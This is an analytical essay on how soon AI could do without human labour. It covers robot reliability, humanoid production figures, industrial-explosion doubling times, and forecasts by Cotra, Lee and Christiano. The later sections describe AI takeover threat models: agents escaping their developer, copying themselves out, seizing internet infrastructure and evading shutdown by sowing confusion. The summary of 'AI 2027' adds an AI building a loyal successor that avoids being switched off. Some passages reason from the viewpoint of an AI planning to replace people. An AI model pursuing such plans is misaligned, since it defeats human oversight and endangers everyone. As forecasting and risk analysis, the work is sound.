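| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

A robot that recovers from nine in ten of its errors therefore does as well as one that makes a tenth as many errors but can't recover from any. Improving recovery may be easier than reducing errors, particularly for AI systems that are better at judging a situation than at controlling a hand.

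Some robots already retry tasks when they fail. In *ENPIRE* (2026), people help AI coding agents set up a robot workstation that can check its own results and reset itself for another attempt. The agents then write control code, test it on real robots and improve it without further human help. The robots learned to install graphics processors in motherboards, which is close to what an AI would need to replace its own failed chips. TweakTown reports a 99 per cent success rate on the study's contact-heavy tasks, but this allows up to eight attempts at each subtask. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 44 per cent chance per attempt would be enough to reach 99 per cent in eight attempts.

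Retrying a task helps only if the robot learns from the failure. RoboColiseum tested GPT-6 Astra on four versions of a task that required putting a block into a box. It succeeded at all four when it had a record of its previous actions, but at only two without one. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

Some mistakes also can't be undone. A robot can try eight times to insert a pin only if none of the first seven attempts bends it. A robot that drops a towel loses a few seconds, but one that drops a silicon wafer destroys months of work, and one that touches the wrong part of a live transformer may destroy itself. The ability to recover from mistakes will therefore make robots useful for moving, sorting and cleaning well before it makes them safe to leave alone with delicate or dangerous equipment.

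Errors matter less when a job consists of separate items. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a 99.4 per cent success rate. At that rate, the chance of folding 850 napkins without a failure is under 1 per cent, but a badly folded napkin doesn't affect the next one. The company's robots have since folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients. Repairing a machine is more like one long job, in which an error can affect later steps.

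### Bodies or brains?

Researchers disagree about whether robots are limited mainly by their hardware or by the software controlling it. The answer affects how soon an AI could do without people. If software is the main limit, a better model could quickly improve existing robots, but if hardware is, someone has to design and build new ones.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks hardware is holding robots back. As Collier summarises his argument in her interview with Cotra and Lee, human hands depend on a very rich sense of touch, and robots don't yet have sensors that can record the signals involved. Without those recordings there is nothing to train on, so more data and bigger models would not help. Collier also gives the usual reply, that robots may not need to copy the hand. Cameras can't do everything a human eye does either, but self-driving cars make up for this with laser and radar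 sensors.

Physical Intelligence's success with the key supports that reply. The task came from the "Robot Olympics", a set of challenges proposed by a robotics researcher who had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he learned that the company's robots had no such sense and did everything by sight. He concluded that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. However, the robots succeeded in only about half of their attempts at these challenges, and a sense of touch might have prevented some of the failures.

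Cotra thinks cognition is more likely to be the bottleneck, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. The results of 2026 mostly support her. GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's score on XDOF's test in two months, and the improvement came from the model rather than from a change to the basic two-armed robot design.

Remote control is another way to tell whether a robot fails because of its body or its software. Many robots learn a task from demonstrations in which a person operates the robot by remote control. If the person can get the robot to do the task, its body must be good enough, and any later failure comes from its software. People with a controller could make the robot dog fetch the ball, so its body was good enough for that task. This test can't show that a robot's body is good enough for tasks that no operator has managed with it, and threading a fine cable through a crowded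 cabinet may well be one of them.

Cotra and Lee agree that better information about robot hands would settle part of the question. Cotra would like to know whether someone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls with experience, but if nobody knows how to build one at any price, Brooks has the stronger case.

Lee accepts that software matters, but he also objects that even a robot with perfect hands has to be cheap to run, energy-efficient and durable, which better software would only partly achieve. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, and a cut finger heals by itself. He compares humanoids to birds. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but they are nowhere near building something that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Matching the human hand might take an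 entirely different technology.

Lee also suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines for them, for example with bigger knobs. An AI that planned to do without people could have such machines built in advance. Its robots would then need less dexterity, but it would have to replace or modify an enormous amount of equipment.

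### Batteries, breakdowns and repairs

Battery life is the easiest of these limits to measure. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots last about two hours on a charge, as do high-endurance drones and underwater robots. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground.

Two hours of battery life may be enough inside a factory. UBTECH has a humanoid that changes its own battery, so it can keep working as long as there are charged ones nearby. Battery life is a more serious limit outdoors. A legged robot walking at 4 kilometres an hour could reach a damaged power line 4 kilometres away, but would have to turn back immediately, with no time for repairs. It would need a vehicle to carry it, and the vehicle would need maintenance too.

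It is much harder to find out how often humanoids break down. Their makers tend to describe intended uses instead of providing verified operating data, according to Stanford HAI. One of the few long records comes from a BMW factory in South Carolina, where Figure's previous model worked for 11 months. It ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. Assuming five-day weeks, it ran for only about five hours a day. This may reflect BMW's schedule rather than a need for downtime or repair, but it is far from the continuous operation that makes up for a robot's slowness.

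Other evidence suggests that robots still need human help. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but reports that many unusual situations required a remote operator. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, calls humanoids "fragile in operation" and dependent on highly structured surroundings (Chan 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*). But software from Skild AI can adapt when a robot's motor jams or it loses part of a limb, which could let a damaged robot keep working until another one repaired it.

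For robots that have to maintain one another, the important figure is the share of their time that repairs would take up. If a robot works for *H* hours between breakdowns and each repair takes *R* hours of another robot's work, that share is about

*R ÷ H*

Suppose a typical repair would take a human technician four hours and a robot is five times slower, so *R* is 20. With 1,000 working hours between breakdowns, the robots would spend 2 per cent of their time on repairs. With 100 hours, which is roughly Lee's example of a robot that fails every week, they would spend 20 per cent. With 20 hours, they would spend all their time on repairs.

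By this estimate, robots that break down every week would be a commercial failure but could still support an AI that didn't need to make a profit. The estimate assumes that spare parts are available and that robots can do the repairs. Repairing a robot's elbow involves small screws, tight spaces and flexible cables, which are among the things robots handle worst. More durable robots would need fewer repairs, but as long as robots can't do them, any robot that breaks down after the people have gone will stay broken.

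### How many humanoids are there?

Companies shipped more than 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, whose figures Chan reports. Growth has been very fast since then. Smart Analytics Global, a market research firm, counted about 19,100 in the first half of 2026 and expects almost 60,000 for the whole year, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). TechNode gives its count for the first half of 2025 as about 5,100. A rival firm, Counterpoint Research (2026), has somewhat different numbers:

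| | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint Research |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments, first half of 2026 | 19,100 | Over 22,000 |
| AGIBOT, the largest maker | 8,400 | 9,700 |
| Unitree, the second largest | 5,900 | Over 7,000 |
| Forecast for all of 2026 | Nearly 60,000 | Over 50,000 |
| Share doing industrial work | Over 70%, including commercial uses | 13% in manufacturing, 5% in logistics |

The totals are close enough for most purposes, since the firms may define humanoids differently. Both firms made their forecasts in August, and these may already be too low. In November, Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reported that the company PrimeBOT had made its 10,000th humanoid, two weeks after its 5,000th. The same report says the company can assemble 240 robots a day, which is only 3,360 in two weeks, so at least one of the figures must be out of date or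 measure something else.

Company targets can be far ahead of deliveries. Counterpoint Research ranks UBTECH fourth, with about 1,000 humanoids delivered in the first half of 2026. UBTECH has raised its 2026 target for the industrial Walker S series to 5,000, so it would have to deliver about 4,000 more in the second half.

The two firms' disagreement about industrial use is more important, because it affects estimates of how much useful work these robots do. Counterpoint's figures imply that about 4,000 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into manufacturing and logistics. Smart Analytics Global's figure implies more than 13,000 in industrial and commercial use. Smart Analytics Global's category is broader, but adding Counterpoint's 19 per cent for service and guidance, such as robots in shops, raises Counterpoint's share to only 37 per cent.

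Smart Analytics Global's 70 per cent must also include many robots that Counterpoint puts under entertainment, research or data collection. A company that rents out dancing robots, for example, is a commercial customer. Counterpoint's narrower categories therefore better show how many humanoids do factory or warehouse work, though even these include pilot projects.

Chan reports, citing Morgan Stanley, that Chinese state-owned companies placed many of the country's humanoid robot orders in 2025, for sites including power plants and data centres. It is unclear from the orders whether the robots will repair turbines, carry boxes or greet visitors. But even if all 60,000 humanoids expected this year could each do one person's job, they would replace less than 1 per cent of the tens of millions of people who, by Cotra's guess, keep today's AI systems running.

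## How fast could robots multiply once they could build one another?

Today's humanoids could replace very few of the people who keep AI running, but robots that build more robots could multiply quickly. Starting from 60,000, nine doublings would give about 31 million robots. That would take nine years if the population doubled every year, or 54 years if each doubling took six years, as the most recent doubling of all the world's robots did.

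Most published estimates of the doubling time for robots that need no human labour fall between about one year and a few years. They all assume that robots able to do every physical job already exist.

### Three stages

The term "industrial explosion" comes from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that divides the process into three stages.

- *AI-directed human labour*: people do the physical work on an AI's instructions, as in Cotra and Lee's earpiece example, while AI also improves whole factories and coordinates large projects. This needs no progress in robotics, so it could come first.
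- *Autonomous robot factories*: robots gradually take over the physical work until people are no longer needed for any of it. Every new robot then adds to the labour available for making robots, and growth feeds itself.
- *Nanotechnology*: very small machines build things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their mass and can absorb materials faster, and Forethought expects the same of machines. Whether anyone could build them is a separate question.

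In the second stage, a network of factories replicates, not a single robot. The doubling time therefore applies to the network, and a part that expands slowly can slow the rest. Many of the first robots may be humanoids, because people designed most existing equipment for human operators, but later ones could take any shape.

### Ten times the output from human workers

Forethought guesses that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace anyone. It multiplies three factors:

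| Factor | Increase | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2× | The very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average, and AI might take people beyond that |
| Better-run organisations | About 3× | Highly productive firms produce 1.7 to 3.7 times the average |
| More manual workers | About 2× | People who lose office jobs to AI move into physical work |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. But the factors may overlap, since some firms are productive because they employ the best workers. More and better workers also need machines to work with. A bottling line that already runs at full speed won't fill more bottles if the staff doubles. With the lowest figures in the table's last column and no extra workers, output would rise by a factor of only 2.7.

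Even that would be useful to an AI that had taken control and kept people at work. The AI could have them build power stations, chip factories and robot plants much faster than they do now.

### How long factories take to produce their own worth

Forethought's preferred estimate of the doubling time for robots starts with American factories:

1. The buildings and equipment in US manufacturing are worth $5.4 trillion.
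2. Manufacturing adds $2.6 trillion of value a year.
3. Factories therefore take 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years, to produce their own worth.

The research note gives both amounts in billions, which must be a slip. Official data for 2022 put the buildings and equipment at $5.464 trillion (CEIC, *United States NIPA 2023*) and the value added at $2.684 trillion (FRED, *Gross Domestic Product*). The mistake doesn't affect the result, because the ratio is still about two.

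Forethought's initial calculation leaves out the cost of labour, which would slow doubling. Construction time would slow it too, since complex factories often take more than a year to build. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. After adjusting for these factors, Forethought estimates a doubling time of a year or less.

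If robots cost as much as the workers they replaced, the estimate would rise from two years to 3.8. Manufacturers paid their employees $1,254 billion in 2022, according to FRED's *Compensation of employees*, or 47 per cent of value added. Spending the same amount on robots would leave only $1,430 billion for new machinery. Running day and night would have to nearly double output to bring the estimate back to two years.

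The simple ratio also ignores two effects that partly offset each other. New factories can start producing before the doubling is complete, which would shorten a two-year doubling time to about 1.4 years. But old machines wear out, and if a tenth of them had to be replaced every year, the doubling time would rise to about 1.8 years.

### How long a robot takes to pay for another

Forethought's other estimate imagines humanoids that can do any physical job as well as a person:

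1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot could work three times the hours and, with good AI direction, be twice as productive. Its work would be worth 6 × $40,000, or $240,000 a year.
3. A humanoid costs about $100,000, within a range of $30,000 to $150,000.
4. The robot therefore pays for its own construction in 100,000 ÷ 240,000 of a year, or five months.

Forethought considers this too simple, mainly because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If a company spreads that cost over ten years, the price of each year's robots covers a tenth of it. But if the number of robots doubles every year, the factories have to double too, and the price of each year's robots must cover a complete new set. This makes the factory part of the price ten times higher, or five times higher if the doubling takes two years.

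If *s* is the share of the robot's price that pays for factories, the corrected payback time *T*, in years, satisfies

*240,000 × T = 100,000 × (1 − s + s × 10 ÷ T)*

The doubling time is 13 months if factories account for 20 per cent of a robot's price, 19 months if they account for 50 per cent, and just over two years if they account for all of it. This agrees with Forethought's corrected range of one to two years. Building factories faster also costs more, and doubling in five months would require building them in weeks. But if half the cost of a robot is human brainwork that AI could do almost for free, the doubling time would halve. Forethought also arrives at about a year or less, but has less confidence in this method.

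Forethought's main text suggests a doubling time of around a year, but the end of its appendix gives "a few years". The longer figure makes more allowance for the difficulties that both methods leave out.

### From dollars to machines

Both calculations treat a dollar of output as a dollar's worth of new robots and factories. But American manufacturers also make cheese, medicines and paper, and a factory that produces its own value in these goods adds no machine tools to the economy. By CEIC's figures, companies that make machinery held only $328 billion of buildings and equipment in 2022, or 6 per cent of the manufacturing total.

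Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, addresses this problem in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). He uses government tables that record what 398 US industries buy from one another, and adds how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. From these he calculates how fast all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they produced. This is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the same mathematician who described self-copying machines. If the rate is *g*, the doubling time is

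*ln 2 ÷ g*, or about *0.69 ÷ g*

The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row adds another complication to the ones above it.

| | Today's working hours | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
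| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume some of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, but the doubling time does not depend much on this price. If robots cost ten times as much and each worker needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time at today's working hours would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

These results support Forethought's estimate of about a year, but only for an economy already organised for growth, where machinery makes up 17 per cent of output instead of 1 per cent and construction 20 per cent instead of 5. In the second part of the series, Binder models how long today's economy would take to get there. Energy is the slowest essential industry to expand. Under the most plausible assumptions, its output takes four to five years to double, then only about two more to double again. Robots multiply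 faster, passing 20 million in about the fourth year if factories run round the clock.

In Binder's model, energy output takes more than two years to double. This is a problem for the forum essay on robotic infrastructure, which gives an AI about a year to build its robot economy in one captured country. An AI could succeed in a year only if it needed a much smaller economy, already had a great many robots, or had much better technology.

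Robots could use better production methods than today's, which companies chose because labour was expensive and people had to be present. Binder assumes today's methods in the first two parts, then examines in the third how much faster an economy could grow without the equipment and services that only human workers need.

### If the assumptions fail

The greatest uncertainty is whether robots will be as capable as the calculations assume. If a $100,000 humanoid could do $240,000 of work a year, factories would be eager to buy one. Yet an article in The Robot Report argues that humanoids at today's prices are not financially feasible for most manufacturers. A robot that worked the same long hours but did a fifth as much would earn $48,000 a year and take 25 months to pay for itself, even before counting the cost of new factories.

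McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* lists four requirements for deploying humanoids widely: they must work safely near people, run for long periods, move and handle objects better, and cost far less. Forethought assumes in its calculation that robots meet the first three.

Robots might also learn to do most jobs but not all of them. The economists Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks "weak links", because output still depends on slowly improving human work even when machines do everything else. Binder replies in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that if people had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This works only if people can learn the remaining task and get to where it needs doing. Such an economy would also stop if the people died, so robots could outlive people only if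 they could do every task themselves.

Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so having to use poorer ores would slow growth only slightly. Oil is a more serious limit, because building an economy four times as large by today's methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. Binder calculates that with round-the-clock shifts, switching to solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4. The solar figure is probably too optimistic, because it allows for only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this is not enough.

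Energy may also set a maximum growth rate. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory needs time to collect the energy to build another factory and its panels. If that takes six months, better robots can't bring the doubling time down to six weeks.

All these calculations also assume that builders can get permits. Binder expects regulation to slow the process but not stop it, because any country that allowed robot factories would become much richer than those that did not. An AI attempting a takeover would have to apply for planning permission if it were hiding behind a company, but could approve its own factories if it already controlled a government.

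### Cheaper robots and shorter doublings

The doubling time could shorten, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make things as they make more of them. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd assumes that the cost of a robot falls by 20 per cent each time production doubles, as the cost of solar panels did. Ten doublings would then cut the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to about $10,000. Todd thinks the price could eventually fall to about $2,000, because a humanoid uses a tenth as much material as a car.

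A $10,000 robot that worked continuously for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance might double that, and electricity would add about 3 cents. Todd expects the total, including AI, to end up below a dollar an hour. At that price, demand could reach a billion robots a year if they could replace human workers.

If costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling, they halve after about three doublings. For the same reason, Forethought expects the growth rate of robots to double after one to five doublings. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, each doubling would be about a fifth shorter than the last, and the number of robots would become infinite in just under five years.

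That is impossible, so something would have to stop the acceleration. Forethought suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But flies and rats are weak evidence about how fast mines and steelworks could copy themselves, because animals are made of cells that grow and divide, and they eat food that other organisms have produced.

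### From 60,000 robots a year to 100 million

A simpler approach is to extrapolate from current production. TechNode reports a forecast that humanoid shipments will rise from this year's 60,000 or so to 500,000 in 2030. Going from 60,000 to 100 million a year, slightly more than the number of cars the world makes, would take

*log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 60,000) ≈ 10.7 doublings*

How long that takes depends on the pace:

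| Pace | Years per doubling | Years to reach 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 | 0.5 | 6 |
| One doubling a year | 1 | 11 |
| Forecast of 500,000 in 2030 | 1.3 | 14 |
| Last doubling of the world's robots | 6 | 64 |

The shortest time is probably too optimistic, because growth is easiest when production is tiny. The longest is probably too pessimistic, because it reflects demand for robots that mostly repeated fixed movements, and companies would want far more robots if they could do anything a person can. In the middle two rows, production would reach 100 million robots a year in about 2037 or 2040.

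An AI might not need nearly that many. At one doubling a year, companies would have made a total of about 31 million humanoids by the end of 2034, which is roughly how many people Cotra guesses keep AI running today. But that calculation only covers the number of robots, not whether they could do the work.

None of this growth would be self-replication. Smartphone sales once doubled about every two years, but people raised the money, built the factories and did much of the work, and growth slowed when most customers had a phone. Robot production could follow the same curve for the same reasons. In a self-replicating system, existing robots make the new ones, so growth can continue without workers or customers.

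This difference matters most for outliving people. If they died, human-run production would stop, however fast it had been growing the day before.

### Magnets, screws, joints and chips

Robot production can't grow faster than the supply of parts. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators (motorised joints), not counting those in its hands, so 100 million similar robots a year would need 2.8 billion actuators. Many humanoids use planetary roller screws to turn a motor's rotation into a strong push or pull. Manufacturers have to grind the threads of these screws very precisely on specialised machines, so they would need more of these machines too.

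If each robot's motors used 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, building 100 million robots a year would take 300,000 tonnes of magnets, roughly as much as the world makes annually now. China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets. After it restricted exports in April 2025, Elon Musk said this had affected production of Optimus. Engineers can design motors without rare earths, but such motors tend to be heavier for the same strength, which is a disadvantage in an arm or leg.

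One reader of Todd's estimate doubts that factories are the main constraint. The reader points out that a car plant depends on several layers of suppliers and can stop for lack of a single part, and that robots need much finer machining and calibration than cars. The reader therefore expects the move from the laboratory to mass production to take 20 years, and compares robots to surgical robots and chipmaking equipment, which the reader says are still made by hand. That comparison now looks too pessimistic for basic humanoids, which companies already ship by the thousand, but it may still apply to robots with hands good enough to repair machinery.

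Binder reports that Epoch AI studied the supply chains for humanoid parts and found that manufacturers could plausibly build 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. Even 5 million a year would require production to double about every seven and a half months from its 2026 level. The research note *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* still lists as an open question whether any essential part comes from a single producer that would be hard to replace.

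Chips are the most disputed constraint. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year, because new capacity takes a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for the delays by building more chip capacity in advance. But he had not studied chips separately, and he acknowledged that his industry categories might hide a bottleneck.

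By Binder's figures, the number of processors the robots would need depends heavily on their software. He assumes that matching a human brain takes about a thousand trillion calculations a second, an estimate that could be a hundred times too high or too low. On that assumption, a server with eight processors could run 30 robots, and 100 million robots working round the clock would need about 27 million processors. If the estimate is a hundred times too low, they would need 2.7 billion.

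### Car factories and bombers

Todd suggests that converting car factories could make growth much faster. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If factories produced half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they could make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it might be possible within five years. Without conversion, if production doubled every year, it would take about 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

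But weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make. Much of a car's weight is pressed steel, and a press that stamps out doors can't grind a roller screw. Binder's model also suggests that reusing existing buildings and equipment would bring forward the first doubling of energy output by a few months at most. Most existing buildings and equipment already produce things people need or, like houses, are of little use for industry. Converting factories might therefore increase the number of robots quickly without doing much to expand the power stations and mines they depend on.

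Todd's precedent is the Second World War, when American car companies switched to making aircraft and tanks. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, a 16-fold increase. Production therefore doubled only about once a year, even though government orders were almost unlimited and the aircraft industry already knew how to build planes that worked.

Much of the increase came from new factories. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944. The plant employed more than 40,000 people at its peak. A crash programme to build robots would also need many human workers at first, because the robots meant to replace them would not exist yet.

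## When might AI manage without people, and could it do so without robots?

A crash programme to build robots would rely on human workers at first. Estimates of when AI could do without those workers differ by decades, and some forecasters think AI might not need conventional robots at all.

### Ten years, fifty years or never

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten. She meant that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep running and growing for centuries.

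She described the likely steps in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours. She expects that in the early 2030s AI will beat the best human experts at any task they can do remotely from a computer. Those systems could direct human labourers to build robots. Within perhaps a year or two, the robots would gather raw materials, run chip factories and do the repairs.

Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10 per cent. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

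The two disagree less about software than these dates suggest. According to Cotra, Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubts it would have enough robots. Once there is a working prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to build 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Even if the prototype were ready in 2027, that would take until at least 2037, which is after Cotra's date. Lee's median of 50 years suggests that he expects the prototype to take 30 or 40.

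### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

"Managing without people" can mean anything from barely surviving to doing better than before. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra divides this range by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it stopped working.

If people were removed from any major sector today, its output would fall to zero. Tractors make farms far more productive, but they would sit idle without people. A sector reaches *adequacy* when its machines can first produce something without people, however little. It reaches *parity* when removing the machines would slow it more than removing the people would, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner now makes a computer play worse.

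Cotra applies the three levels to AI research and to AI production, which gives six milestones:

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Very close; expected within a couple of years | Machines can just about make and run AI without people |
| Parity | Perhaps a couple of years later | Losing the machines would cost more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Within another year | People only get in the way, in mines and power stations as well as laboratories |

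When she wrote the post, earlier in 2026, she thought AI agents left to do research alone would probably get stuck within weeks. She wasn't sure, because nobody would test this by handing research over to AI systems that were only barely adequate. The same uncertainty would apply to production, where the test would be far more expensive.

She expects AI systems that have reached research supremacy to learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need. Production would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

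Self-sufficiency falls near production adequacy, though adequacy may not be quite enough. Suppose that chip factories without people could make *q* processors a year, and that a share *f* of all working processors fails each year. The number in use would settle at

*q ÷ f*

If *q* were 100,000 and *f* were 9 per cent, the AI systems could keep about 1.1 million processors running. If they had started with 12 million, the number would fall by more than nine-tenths before levelling off. They would survive, but Cotra's definition requires them to keep making more copies of themselves, and to do that they would have to increase production again.

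Production supremacy is much further along the scale. Cotra thinks that by then every country would depend entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. She doesn't claim that a takeover would have to wait until then.

### Slow robots and fast software

Six years before the debate, Lee visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, since they needed no major breakthrough, but he suspects a mixture of reliability problems, the human labour needed for maintenance, and low profit margins.

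Driverless cars are his other example. About ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 per cent would take. The technology now works, but Lee expects Waymo to need years more to build enough cars and get permission to run them. He reasons that if a box on wheels and a car can take this long, a humanoid that has to do everything will take longer.

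Cotra bases her forecast on AI becoming much more intelligent overall while companies automate physical work alongside software, as many are already trying to do. By the time AI is clever enough to run the whole production chain, earlier systems would already be running much of it, so companies could upgrade their existing machines instead of starting from nothing.

In a note to her January post, Cotra also gives a reason to think that the AI industry will move faster than Waymo. AI companies and chip designers like new technology, and they don't face the heavy regulation of a consumer-facing industry. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can try to take over the supplier's work. This argument is convincing for chip design and data centres, but less convincing for nuclear power stations and mines, where regulators have a lot of influence and an accident can close a site for months.

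The examples reflect a disagreement about which period of history to trust. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change usually point to the past 150 years, when economies at the technological frontier grew at about 2 per cent a year through electricity, television and computers. People who expect rapid change look at several thousand years, over which growth sped up from perhaps a tenth of a per cent a year. The first group also discounts forecasts of rapid change because it has heard many predictions of a revolution that never came, while the second discounts warnings about bottlenecks because it has heard many vague ones and found, on looking into them, that the bottlenecks would still allow growth far above 2 per cent.

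### Forecasters expected too little of AI, but what about factories?

Benjamin Todd, whose estimate of future robot costs appeared in the previous section, compared 18 months of AI predictions with actual results in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

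Forecasts of self-sufficient AI shouldn't all be brought forward by a similar amount, because a mathematics score can improve as soon as a company trains a better model, but a mine can't double its output that way. Some past robotics forecasts also predicted progress too early, including Lee's own article about delivery robots.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, another debate with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a reason for the difference. He thinks AI can learn to handle unusual situations, but will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can learn. A model can attempt a million mathematics problems overnight, but a robot learning to deal with a cracked furnace lining has to wait until one cracks or somebody cracks one on purpose. Once one robot has learned the repair, though, its software can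 be shared with every other robot, whereas human apprentices can't copy a skill from one another in this way.

Todd's finding therefore probably applies to the control of robots, where scores on real-robot tests doubled in two months this autumn. It is weaker evidence about power stations and chip factories, which take years to build. It also may not settle the argument between Cotra and Lee, because Lee already accepts that AI may be clever enough within a decade. Faster progress in software should change his forecast only if it also makes robots more durable, cheaper to repair or quicker to manufacture.

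### Christiano's three years

Some forecasts put an AI takeover much earlier than any of these forecasts put self-sufficiency. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of a takeover within three years, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. He considers it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but hopes the real risk is lower because governments will slow development down.

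In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimated that the risk of takeover within a year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and that without a slowdown there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by then. His main reason, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that AI systems are doing more and more of the work of developing AI. He had long been more optimistic, believing that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

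Three years from November 2026 is November 2029, more than six years before the date by which Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not. This may mean Christiano thinks an AI could take over without robots, but that depends on what he means by takeover and how he expects it to happen.

He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. His definition doesn't require anyone to die, or the AI to be able to manage without people, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon afterwards.

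The methods he describes are mostly social and digital. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his view that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could create so much confusion that people in the street couldn't tell whether the problem was the AI, the government or a technology company. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises a longer sequence from the podcast, in which AI agents gain control of the company that made them and copy themselves out of it. Billions of copies then take control of infrastructure that runs over the internet, and finally overthrow the US government.

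None of these steps needs a robot that can build another robot. The AI uses computers, networks and institutions that people have already built and presumably continue to maintain. Christiano doesn't rule out a role for robots, and he may expect a superintelligence to acquire them quickly. But his forecast doesn't require AI to become self-sufficient within three years, so it is compatible with Cotra's.

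In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) accepts that escaped AI agents deserve serious concern, but he doubts that they will lead to AI overthrowing governments by military force. He quotes a version of the scenario from Cotra in which governments and armed forces depend fully on AI systems, which could therefore seize "hard power". This disagreement is about who commands the weapons, and an AI could command weapons without being able to manufacture them.

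### The order of events in *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed scenario puts takeover and robots in the same order. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In one of its two endings, the company keeps using an AI that its own researchers suspect of working against them:

1. *Late 2027.* The AI designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. It could attempt an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works through existing politics. December is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future.
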